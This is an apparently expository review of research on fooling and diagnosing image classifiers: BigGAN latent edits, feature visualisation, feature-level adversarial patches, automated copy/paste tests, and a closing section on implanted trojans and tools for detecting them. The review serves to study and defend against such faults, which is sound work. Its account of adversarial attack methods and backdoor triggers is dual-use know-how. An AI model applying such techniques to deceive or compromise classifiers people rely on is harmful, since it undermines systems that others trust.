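The researchers used the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep generator and could make edits at 18 points, mostly the outputs of its residual blocks. For each test, they randomly drew a latent vector $z$, a class $y$ for the generator to draw and a target class $t$. They skipped the image if the classifier didn't initially label it $y$. Otherwise, an optimiser searched for an edit that would change the label to $t$. This is difficult because $t$ is usually unrelated to $y$. In the published examples, the label changes from Pomeranian to "red king crab" and from redshank, a wading bird, to "ram".

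If $x'$ is the edited image, the optimiser tries to reduce

$$\ell = \max_j f_j(x') - f_t(x')$$

The loss $\ell$ is the gap between the classifier's highest confidence in any class and its confidence in the target class. It reaches zero when the target class ranks first. The optimiser follows the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to every activation it may change.

The size of an edit is again its $\ell_2$ norm, in standard deviations. A limit $L$ on this size starts at 1 and rises slightly after every step $k$:

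$$L_{k+1} = 1.03\,L_k + 0.1$$

Whenever the edit grows past the limit, the program shrinks it to fit. The search ends when the classifier outputs $t$, and the size of the edit at that point is the measurement. A typical search took on the order of 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor. Dunn and colleagues ran it four times for each classifier, allowing edits at all 18 points, the first six, the middle six or the last six.

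### The five judges

The slowly rising limit is meant to keep edits too small to change the true label, but it can't guarantee this, so five people checked the images. They first saw the unedited picture and said whether it showed class $y$, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. They could open a web image search if they didn't know what a class, such as redshank, looks like. If the majority rejected the picture, the researchers dropped it. Otherwise, the judges who had accepted it decided whether the edited version still showed the same class.

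The judges rejected more than a quarter of the unedited images overall, with between 39 and 69 rejections per experiment. For one classifier, they rejected 69 of 164 unedited images in the first-six experiment, but only 43 of 166 in each of the middle-six and last-six experiments. This difference is odd because only the edits differed between the three experiments, so the unedited images should have been almost identical. The judges were probably stricter in the first-six experiment, which makes that classifier's first-six result a little less certain.

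About 80 percent of the edited images kept their label, according to the follow-up by Dunn and colleagues in 2021.

### Four classifiers and four groups of layers

Two of the classifiers, the standard ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4, had ordinary training. EfficientNet-B4 was the most accurate classifier whose trained weights the researchers could get, and it had also learned from unlabelled photographs.

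The other two were ResNet-50s with adversarial training, in which an optimiser makes the most damaging small pixel change it can find to each training photograph, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway. One was trained against changes with a limited $\ell_2$ norm, and the other against changes of at most 4/255 to any pixel value. The 2020 paper gives the $\ell_2$ limit as 0.3, which is almost certainly a misprint for 3, the figure in the 2021 paper, since both papers report that the classifier gets 35 percent of images right under attack at the stated limit.

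The table gives the mean size of the edits that produced the target label, next to each classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | All 18 | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ($\ell_2$) | 58% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
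| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ($\ell_\infty$) | 55% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

In the generator's last six layers, fooling the $\ell_2$ adversarially trained ResNet-50 took an edit 19 times as large as fooling the ordinary one. This isn't very surprising, because late edits resemble the pixel changes it was trained against. But in the first six layers, an edit of 33 was enough to fool the adversarially trained network, while the ordinary one needed 89. Earlier work by Dong Yin and colleagues similarly found that adversarially trained classifiers did worse on artificial fog and smooth wave patterns.

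EfficientNet-B4 was harder to fool than the ordinary ResNet-50 in every column, and it matched the adversarially trained networks in the middle layers. So a classifier can be more robust to both coarse and fine changes. The trade-off in this table comes with adversarial training against pixel changes, not with robustness in general.

None of the four classifiers was robust in an absolute sense. When the search could edit all 18 points, it succeeded on more than 80 percent of the starting images for each classifier.

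### What the numbers can't show

Only numbers within the same column can be soundly compared, because an edit of a given size means something different in each layer. The 89 and 7.4 in the ordinary ResNet-50's row therefore don't show that it depends on fine features more than coarse ones. The reversal between the first and last columns still holds, because a change of units would multiply all four numbers in a column by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

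A second problem, visible in the all-layer column, is that the search can miss the smallest edit. Any edit to the middle six layers is also an edit to all 18, with zeros everywhere else, so the smallest all-layer edit cannot be larger than the smallest middle-layer edit. Yet for the $\ell_2$-trained network the search found 36 for all layers and 21 for the middle ones, which means it overestimated the smallest all-layer edit by at least 70 percent. Two other classifiers show the same impossible ordering. Every number in the table is therefore an upper bound on the edit needed, and nobody knows how loose the bounds are.

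A likely cause is the optimiser, Adam, a standard method that at first changes every number by about the same amount, regardless of how much that number matters. Most of the generator's activations are in its late layers, so a search over all layers makes most of its allowed change there, even when changing the middle layers would be more effective.

The sizes also make the differences between classifiers look bigger than they were during the search. Adam's first step moves each activation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Even in the smallest grid, with its 32,768 activations, this adds up to a size of about 5.4, well over the starting limit of 1. The edit therefore probably sat at the limit for most of the search, and its final size mainly records how many steps the search took. Solving the rule for the limit gives

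$$L_k \approx 4.33 \times 1.03^k - 3.33$$

By this formula, the ordinary ResNet-50's 89 in the first six layers corresponds to about 104 steps, and the $\ell_2$-trained network's 33 to about 72. In the last six layers, the figures are about 31 steps for the ordinary network and 119 for the $\ell_2$-trained one. The networks rank the same way in steps, but the gap between 104 and 72 is smaller than the gap between 89 and 33. Because the limit grows this way, a few images that are hard to fool can also raise a mean. But they are unlikely to explain the reversal, because it also appears in the researchers' plots of how many images had been fooled at each size.

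One sentence in the 2020 paper misdescribes the last column of the table. It calls the average sizes needed for the adversarially trained classifiers in the final six layers "lower", but the table lists 141 and 102 for them and 24 and 7.4 for the others. The table is right and "lower" is a mistake, because the rest of that paragraph describes these classifiers as more robust to fine changes, which would mean higher numbers.

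### Why adversarial training might make coarse changes worse

Dunn and colleagues suggest that the cause is texture. On their account, ordinary classifiers depend mainly on fine detail, which small pixel changes can corrupt, so adversarial training makes a network rely on coarse features instead. These can be just as unreliable, since a feature such as background colour may predict the object well in ImageNet but badly elsewhere.

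The premise about texture is in dispute, since Burgert and colleagues point to local shape instead. They also found that better training reduces the dependence on local shape. When they broke up small parts of objects, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent of its accuracy, more than twice as much as the standard one. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) uses a different measure and still finds a texture bias in convolutional networks, but finds transformers almost balanced between texture and shape. The explanation could hold either way, because the shape of an ear is also a finer feature than the layout of a scene. Adversarial training might make a network rely less on ear shapes and more on scene layouts, just as it might make it rely less on fur texture and more on outlines.

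A simpler explanation is that the adversarially trained networks are weaker classifiers. They get 58 and 55 percent of ordinary photographs right, against 76 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. If a network is barely confident in the right answer, a smaller change can make it choose a wrong one. In the first-six column, the four classifiers rank in the same order by accuracy as by edit size, which fits this explanation. Dropping the images that a classifier got wrong at the start doesn't remove the problem, because it can still have low confidence in its correct answers. Testing an ordinary classifier with about 58 percent accuracy could check this, but the experiment didn't include one.

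A smaller experiment on handwritten digits also fits the simpler explanation. The adversarially trained network was 98 percent accurate and the ordinary one over 99 percent. Adversarial training helped against fine changes but made no difference against coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues attribute this to digits being too simple to have many coarse features, which is also possible.

The best evidence that ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully explain robustness comes from a study that didn't use a generator. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on existing datasets. One of these, ObjectNet, contains photos that people took at home of household objects, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than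 their lower ImageNet scores would predict, but their losses on noise, blur and similar corruptions were in line with those scores. If the networks were just weaker overall, they should have done worse than predicted on both.

They also measured the background gap, as Sauer and Geiger had done. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with the strongest $\ell_2$ training by 18.9 percent in relative terms, compared with 9.7 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50.

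Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a model simple enough to solve, a linear predictor with weights $\theta$. If an attacker may change the input by up to $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the expected squared error becomes

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attack acts as a penalty on large weights. Suppose the object and its background carry nearly the same signal. A weight of 1 on the object alone has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, while a weight of ½ on each has a norm of about 0.71. Using the background therefore makes the predictor harder to attack, because the attacker has to spread its budget over two features. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the norm in the penalty is the sum of the absolute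 weights, which is 1 in both cases, so there is nothing to gain unless the background signal is on a larger scale than the object's.

This mechanism doesn't require ordinary classifiers to depend on texture, but it doesn't fit the BigGAN table perfectly. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network should have suffered less from coarse edits than the $\ell_2$-trained one, but slightly smaller edits were enough to affect it (29 against 33). This is only a weak objection, because the two networks also differ in training method and in the strength of the attacks they trained on.

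The trade-off may not always hold either. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a similar simple model and found that adversarial changes to the training data can make a classifier rely less on a misleading feature. With $\ell_\infty$ changes, this happens when the misleading feature is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the reliable feature is much easier to learn. Their experiments used artificial data, so it isn't clear which case ImageNet resembles.

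Part of the gap between the ordinary ResNet-50's 89 and the adversarially trained network's 33 may also come from the search itself. Adversarial training gives a classifier gradients that line up better with changes people can see, as Moayeri and colleagues mention in passing. The BigGAN search follows those gradients, so it may be better at finding coarse edits for adversarially trained networks. If so, 89 is a looser upper bound than 33. Running several different optimisers on each classifier would help to settle this.

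### Classifiers with a known fault

Nobody knows in advance which features a published classifier wrongly depends on, so there is no way to check whether an edit has found the right one. For their 2021 study, Dunn and colleagues therefore created classifiers with known faults by retraining them on small collections of ImageNet photographs, a few hundred each, with some labels deliberately wrong. In one collection, they labelled every castle or palace "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They confirmed that the classifier had learned this rule by testing it on two further sets of photographs, one that followed the rule and one that broke it.

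They then generated 200 tests for each faulty classifier, half in each direction, with edits only in the first six of the 18 layers. This time the wrong answer had to win by a margin $c$, so the search continued until

$$\max_{j \neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x') + c < 0$$

The optimiser had no information about the fault. The researchers compared each pair of pictures by eye and counted how often the relevant feature had changed in the direction expected from the fault.

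| Injected rule | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if sloping down, ballpoint pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
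| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves present, lemon if absent | 69% | 11% |

The search did best on features that cover much of the picture, such as colour strength and sky. It did worst on the slope of a tool and on which side of a mug the handle is, possibly because a handle can't move gradually from right to left without passing through odd pictures of a mug with two handles or none. The results also depend on the generator. Removing leaves from an orange was easy, but adding them to a lemon rarely happened, probably because BigGAN seldom generates lemons with leaves. A low percentage can also mean that the classifier learned some other feature that is correlated with the intended one.

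These results are good evidence that coarse edits can expose a fault of this kind, but Dunn and colleagues don't report how often the same changes appear when the classifier has no injected fault. Alps are often bright and volcanoes often dull, so a search that turns one into the other might wash out the colours for any classifier. The 94 percent therefore needs a baseline, but they compare it with zero, on the grounds that pixel changes and fixed corruptions can't alter such features at all. They also knew which feature to look for, and someone who didn't would struggle to spot the sloping screwdriver from 21 percent of the pictures.

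When they tried the same pairs of classes on EfficientNet-B4 without an injected fault, they easily found at least 200 failures per pair, but the pictures didn't suggest a simple rule. They concluded that the classifier depends largely on features that have no name in ordinary language. That may be right, but several nameable features could also have changed at once without anyone being able to separate them.

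### Do pixel-based tests find the same faults?

Across 1,000 starting images, every edit changed the picture by more than the usual pixel limits allow, so ordinary pixel tests could not have produced the edited images. The two kinds of test could still expose the same weakness, however. To check this, Dunn and colleagues gave images that had fooled an ordinary classifier to the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which have largely overcome the weakness that pixel tests exploit.

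On images made to fool EfficientNet-B4, the adversarially trained networks got 56 and 53 percent of the pixel tests right, close to their normal accuracy on photographs, but only 27 and 24 percent of the BigGAN edits. The gap was smaller on images made to fool the ordinary ResNet-50, where they got 36 and 32 percent of the pixel tests right and 25 and 22 percent of the BigGAN edits.

The researchers take this to mean that the two methods find different faults. Judging by the EfficientNet figures, adversarial training seems to fix one problem and leave the other. But the BigGAN edits are much larger changes, which a weak classifier may get wrong simply because it is weak. And if about a fifth of the edits altered the true label, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 80 percent. A fairer comparison would include the adversarially trained networks' scores on the unedited BigGAN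 images, which the paper doesn't give.

### Transformers and image-text classifiers

All four classifiers in the 2020 study were convolutional networks. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and use attention to relate each patch to all the others. Nobody appears to have repeated the layer-group test on a transformer, or on a classifier trained with captioned images, in 2025 or 2026, though several recent studies are similar to parts of it.

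In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) compared how a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer detect glasses in pictures of faces. Their generator was StyleGAN2, whose layers also run from coarse to fine. They changed one channel at a time by a fixed amount and recorded which channels strongly reduced the classifier's score. A separate vision-language model then judged whether each change affected the glasses or something irrelevant. Of the channels that mattered to the ResNet-50, 65 percent affected the glasses, compared with 41 percent for the transformer. The transformer responded more to face width and lighting, while the ResNet-50 responded more to eyebrows, clothing and frame style.

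Both classifiers were over 99 percent accurate on this task, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference, but training might. The ResNet-50 had adapted all its weights to faces, while the transformer kept its original weights and learned only two new layers on top. The counts for each layer are even harder to use, because Chen and colleagues tested up to 15 channels in each coarse or middle layer and only five in each of the finest layers, which biases the totals towards coarse features. They also describe the irrelevant channels for the glasses task as mostly middle-to-late in one passage and as confined to coarse features in another.

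For image-text classifiers, the closest evidence concerns the trade-off, not the layers. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish". *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary CLIP models with adversarially trained versions. The adversarially trained versions did worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, where they averaged 34 percent, and on photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck to them, where they averaged 32 percent. The paper describes the models' accuracy on standard ImageNet as comparable, which counts somewhat against the idea that adversarially trained models fail only because they are weaker overall. But difficult photographs differ from easy ones in many ways, so these results can't show whether coarse changes caused the lower scores.

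A milder kind of training has a similar limit. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on one family of corruptions, such as blur, improved on that family but not on others.

Repeating the layer-group test on a strong transformer might also be harder than it was on a ResNet-50. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to search for images of one class that a classifier assigns to another. When the search targeted a specific wrong class on ViT-H, a large vision transformer, it produced images with visible artefacts, which inflated its success rate. This didn't happen with the other classifiers. If BigGAN edits produced similar artefacts, the size of the edit would measure how much the image could be damaged before the classifier's answer changed, and the judges would have to discard many of the images. *Semantic Robustness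 Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related difficulty with CLIP. Its test sequences gradually change one property, such as making a triangular samosa rounder, and it remained hard to keep the class fixed without introducing artefacts.

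## Finding the features a classifier associates with a class

The edited pictures that fooled EfficientNet-B4 didn't reveal a simple rule. A more direct approach is to search for the features that a classifier associates with a particular class. Researchers can search for a whole image that gives the class a very high score, or for a small addition to a photograph that makes the classifier output the class. Either result only suggests what the classifier has learned, so they still have to check it with ordinary photographs.

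### Optimising a generator's input to excite one unit

The simplest version of this search needs no generator. A researcher picks a unit, which is a single number in the classifier's output or in one of its layers, then starts from a random image and follows the gradient to adjust the pixels step by step so that the unit's value rises. This technique, called feature visualisation, reliably produces high values, but the images usually look like noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) link this noise to the patterns found in pixel perturbations. They reduce it by penalising fine detail and by looking for images that keep the unit's value high after small shifts and rotations.

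Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimised the input of a generator instead of the pixels. Their generator is older than BigGAN and takes no class. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, so its input $v$ is a list of 4,096 such activations. To excite the unit for class $k$, they searched for

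$$v^* = \arg\max_v \big(\, l_k(G(v)) - \lambda \|v\| \,\big)$$

where $l_k$ is the classifier's raw score for the class. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.005$, discourages extreme inputs. They also kept every number in $v$ within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images a lot.

The search can only reach images that the generator can produce, so most of the results show recognisable objects in plausible colours. These images can also suggest which parts of a scene a unit responds to. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites the "lawn mower" unit, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the grass matters. If the optimised image also contains grass, Nguyen and colleagues are more confident that the unit responds to grass.

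The method's main weakness is that it tends to produce almost the same image every time. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, it kept returning close-ups against a green background, much like the nine training photographs that excited the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, got more variety by updating $v$ as follows:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(v_t) - v_t\big) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log f_k(G(v_t))}{\partial v_t} + \text{noise}$$

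To compute $R(v)$, they generate the image $G(v)$ and pass it through the layers of CaffeNet that produced the original activations. The $\epsilon_1$ term pulls $v$ towards inputs that correspond to realistic images, and the $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's confidence in class $k$. The noise is meant to stop the search from settling on one image, but the best version used almost none, so most of the added variety must have come from the $\epsilon_1$ term.

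The same procedure works for units inside the classifier. Earlier researchers had identified one unit in AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, as a face detector. The varied images that activated it included human faces and dog faces, but also the windows of a house, whereas a single optimised image would have shown only one of these.

### How much of the image comes from the generator

A generator trained on photographs makes images look realistic regardless of what the classifier has learned. Olah and colleagues place the possible constraints on the image search along a spectrum, from no constraint, which produces noise, to the strongest, which amounts to looking through a collection of real photographs. They warn that with generators, which are close to the strong end, it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the generator.

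Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes. For the other half, they cut ImageNet photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator with all three classifiers. The images for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, so the generator doesn't make every image look natural.

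This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness can come from the classifier. It's weaker evidence that the grass under a lawn mower does, because the generator also learned from photographs of mowers on lawns and may add grass whether or not the classifier responds to it. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, which would tend to favour features the generator usually produces.

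The generator produced its best images for CaffeNet, whose activations it had learned to invert, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. So a strange image of a class doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has learned the class badly.

Tests on real data can settle some of these doubts. When Nguyen and his co-authors generated videos to excite a network that recognises human activities, the frames didn't follow one another smoothly, which suggested that the network didn't use their order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and its output hardly changed. Olah and colleagues also used real images to check what a unit responded to. One optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, while a more varied set suggested fur. Real photographs supported the fur interpretation, and the unit even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

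*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, raises the concern that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading feature that a classifier relies on. A generator that produces only natural scenes could hide such a feature.

### Feature-level adversarial images

An image that activates the "fly" unit shows what is typical of flies, but a developer may want to know what makes a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. Casper and colleagues designed a method in 2021 to answer such questions. They define a feature-level adversarial image as one that causes a wrong answer through a feature people can see and describe. The method is meant for diagnosis, since a developer who can describe the feature can look for the same fault in real photographs.

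The method keeps BigGAN's weights fixed and optimises a change $\delta$ to the activations inside one of its blocks. The researchers found that small changes to the generator's input helped as well. They studied an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried three ways of putting the feature into a picture:

- In the patch variant, BigGAN draws a small square picture, which covers one sixteenth of a photograph.
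- In the region variant, BigGAN draws the whole picture, and the optimiser replaces a square of activations at a fixed position, across all channels.
- In the generalised patch variant, the researchers start with a region edit, find the tenth of the pixels that it changed most, and cut out that shape. They can then place the cut-out on any photograph.

The patch variant generally worked best, and the region variant applies only to pictures that BigGAN has drawn.

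To find a feature that the classifier associates with target class $k$, the optimiser solves

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[-\log f_k(a) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\big], \qquad a = A(x, \delta, t, l)$$

Here $A$ assembles the finished picture $a$ from a starting image $x$, the change $\delta$, a random transformation $t$ such as a blur or rotation, and a random location $l$, which the region variant omits. The first term is small when the classifier is confident in class $k$. Because the loss averages over many images, transformations and locations, a feature that works in only one photograph has a high loss. This matters for diagnosis because such a feature reveals little about the classifier in general.

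The second part of the loss makes the feature easier to interpret:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 \text{TV}(a) + \lambda_2 L_D(P(a)) + \lambda_3 H\big(f'(P(a))\big) + \lambda_4 \log f'_k(P(a))$$

$\text{TV}$, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises noisy patterns. $P(a)$ is the feature cut out of the picture and enlarged. $L_D$ is large when BigGAN's discriminator classifies that cut-out as fake. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier $f'$, and it is low when the cut-out looks clearly like one class. The last term penalises the cut-out for looking like class $k$. Together, the last three terms favour a realistic picture of something other than class $k$. The researchers used adversarially trained classifiers for $f'$, which made the features easier to interpret.

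The last term is meant to keep the true label correct, because "fly" would be a reasonable answer if the patch showed a fly. It doesn't always work. One patch meant to make the classifier answer "pufferfish" looked like a crane to both people and the classifier, but its colours and patterning resembled a pufferfish. Casper and his co-authors suspect that the crane's finer details fade when the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph, which makes the pufferfish colours more prominent.

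### What the generator contributes

To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues compared the full patch variant with six versions that left out the generator, one or more of the last three terms, or all of these. The version without any of them optimises pixels directly, as Tom Brown and colleagues had done in 2017. For each version, they made patches for randomly chosen target classes until they had 250 that the classifier didn't assign to the target class when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

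The pixel version was the least effective of the seven at raising this confidence. It also produced noisier patterns and less coherent objects, even though its patches started as BigGAN pictures. The generator therefore made the patches more effective and easier to interpret. The discriminator seems less important, since the full method and the version without the discriminator gave the most realistic patches. However, realism was measured by the confidence of another classifier, Inception-v3, and not by people's judgement.

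For comparison, the researchers also pasted in natural photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. Average confidence in the target class was 0.0024 with these patches and 0.0018 with patches cut from the centre of such photographs. A classifier that spread its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001. A small picture of the target object therefore has almost no effect on average, so a patch that works must contain something that influences the classifier more than an ordinary example of the class does.

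A patch may raise the classifier's confidence in the target class through a feature people notice, such as a pattern of coloured circles, or through a subtler pattern that they overlook. One way to narrow this down is to print and photograph the patches, which would disturb many fine patterns. Casper and his co-authors made 100 more patches, printed the ten with the highest confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The mean confidence in the target class across these 90 photographs was 0.312, more than half the confidence the patches had produced on screen.

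This shows that at least some of the patches don't depend on exact pixel values. But 0.312 is the average for the best ten of 100 patches, and the standard deviation is 0.318, so the patches evidently worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. The 90 photographs also aren't independent, because each patch appears in nine of them. A coarse pattern that people overlook could survive printing too.

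### The copy/paste test

A copy/paste test replaces the generated feature with a natural object. Casper and colleagues noticed brightly coloured circles in patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies. If the circles were responsible, a real object with coloured circles should have the same effect. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the classifier went from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent confidence in "fly".

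People might call the picture "bee" or "traffic light", which is also an ImageNet class, but nobody would call it "fly", so the ambiguity about its true label isn't a problem here. The traffic light also contains none of the optimised pixels, so a hidden pattern in the generated patch can't explain the result. The idea for the test came from the generator, but the test uses real photographs, so the generator's flaws don't affect the result.

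The result still doesn't show that the classifier associates coloured circles with flies, because a traffic light also has a dark housing and a straight pasted edge, and it may cover part of the bee. Pasting in a plain dark rectangle, or coloured balls without a housing, would help separate these explanations.

The results also depend on how the researchers selected their examples. A person first looked at the generated features and decided which natural object they resembled. The researchers then tried up to ten natural patches for each pair of classes, tested the chosen patch on 50 photographs, and showed the six in which confidence in the target class rose most. The published averages cover only those six, so they show that the mistake occurs, but not how often a traffic light makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly. The classifier's 55 percent confidence in the bee also suggests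 that it was unsure about this photograph to begin with.

### Features that depend on the source class

Feature visualisation probably wouldn't have led anyone to the traffic light. It looks for an image that gives "fly" the highest score, with no reference to bees:

$$\max_x \; l_{\text{fly}}(x)$$

The patch search instead looks for a feature that works when there is already a bee in the picture:

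$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{bees}}\big[\log f_{\text{fly}}(A(x, \delta, t, l))\big]$$

The first search can return any feature typical of flies, such as wings and large eyes. Bees have these too, so adding them to a photograph of a bee may not change the classifier's answer. The second search looks only for features that shift the classifier from "bee" to "fly".

Casper and colleagues compared their patches with feature visualisation for the same pairs of classes. The patches suggested that a blue object could make the classifier call an Indian elephant an African elephant, and a copy/paste test confirmed it. The feature visualisation images were no bluer for African elephants than for Indian ones, and those for flies showed only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light. The comparison was based on six images per class, judged by people who already knew the answers.

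The features also changed with the source class. Patches that made the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies looked different from patches that made it mistake bees for flies. The researchers tried pasting bees into photographs of traffic lights, but the same group acknowledged in a later paper that these examples did not cause the intended misclassification.

Casper and his co-authors accept that feature visualisation may work just as well for features that are merely typical of a class. Their method linked "barbershop" to the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible association. It also linked "bikini" to a particular type of skin, which they regard as a socially harmful bias.

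### Automated copy/paste tests

Having a person interpret the patches is slow, and the person may see what they expect to see. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced this step with a search through natural images. They call the method SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

1. Use BigGAN to make ten feature-level patches that shift the classifier from the source class to the target.
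2. Pass these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and record the activations just before its output layer.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the generated patches, leaving out any for which the classifier ranks the target class in its top ten.
4. Paste the 300 images into 50 photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

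A person looks at the images only at the end. The researchers first applied SNAFUE to all nine ImageNet copy/paste results they knew of, three of them from the 2021 study. For each one, it found natural images that worked, and in most cases their features were similar to those people had found by hand.

They then tested a ResNet-18 on 5,000 pairs, matching each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. An image's success rate is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class after the image is pasted in, minus the share it assigned to that class before. SNAFUE selected 50,000 natural images of things other than the target class, and 6.9 percent of them had a success rate of at least 50 percent, compared with 10.4 percent of images cut from photographs of the target class and screened in the same way.

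The 10.4 percent is not directly comparable to the average confidence of 0.0018 for similar patches in the earlier study, because that study chose target classes at random, while SNAFUE used pairs that were already easy to confuse. SNAFUE also used larger patches, covering about 15 percent of the picture instead of 6, and kept only the best ones.

Many of the selected images had an obvious common theme. Pictures of cats made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Both associations probably come from the training photographs. Others, such as the association of red and orange cars with fiddler crabs, look more like accidents of how the network represents images. SNAFUE relies on the classifier to exclude pictures of the target class, so it could select a picture of a tricycle that the classifier didn't recognise.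 A person should therefore check the pasted images before counting a result as a mistake.

Results were much weaker for unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic-related objects, with driverless cars in mind. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. Either SNAFUE failed to find the right natural objects, or the generated patches relied on patterns that no natural object has.

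### Finding implanted trojans

A tool can produce interesting images without helping anyone find a fault. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, cites experiments in which feature visualisations gave people no better insight into a network than samples of the data did. A proper test needs a known fault, such as those Dunn and colleagues trained into their classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) also trained in faults, but used the whole of ImageNet and asked other people to find them.

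They implanted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network output an unrelated class when a certain trigger is present. Four of the triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face, four were styles of the whole image, such as a wood-grain look, and four were natural objects, such as a fork. The pasted pictures produced the intended wrong answer 92 to 98 percent of the time, and the natural objects only 31 to 43 percent.

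The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for the classifier's answer. Even when the images contained a pasted trigger, most did not reliably locate it better than a simple edge detector. Only one tool, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the classifier's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that create or find images without having seen the trigger. For each trojan, people looked at ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each tool's images. The table averages the results they list for each trojan.

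| Tool | Pasted pictures | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, optimised activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| BigGAN, retrained weights | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, smooth images | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, internal units, smooth images | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
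| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, internal units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

"Smooth images" means a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. "Fourier" means the search adjusts wave patterns instead of pixels. In the second row, the researchers retrained BigGAN itself so that it could generate many different patches instead of one at a time.

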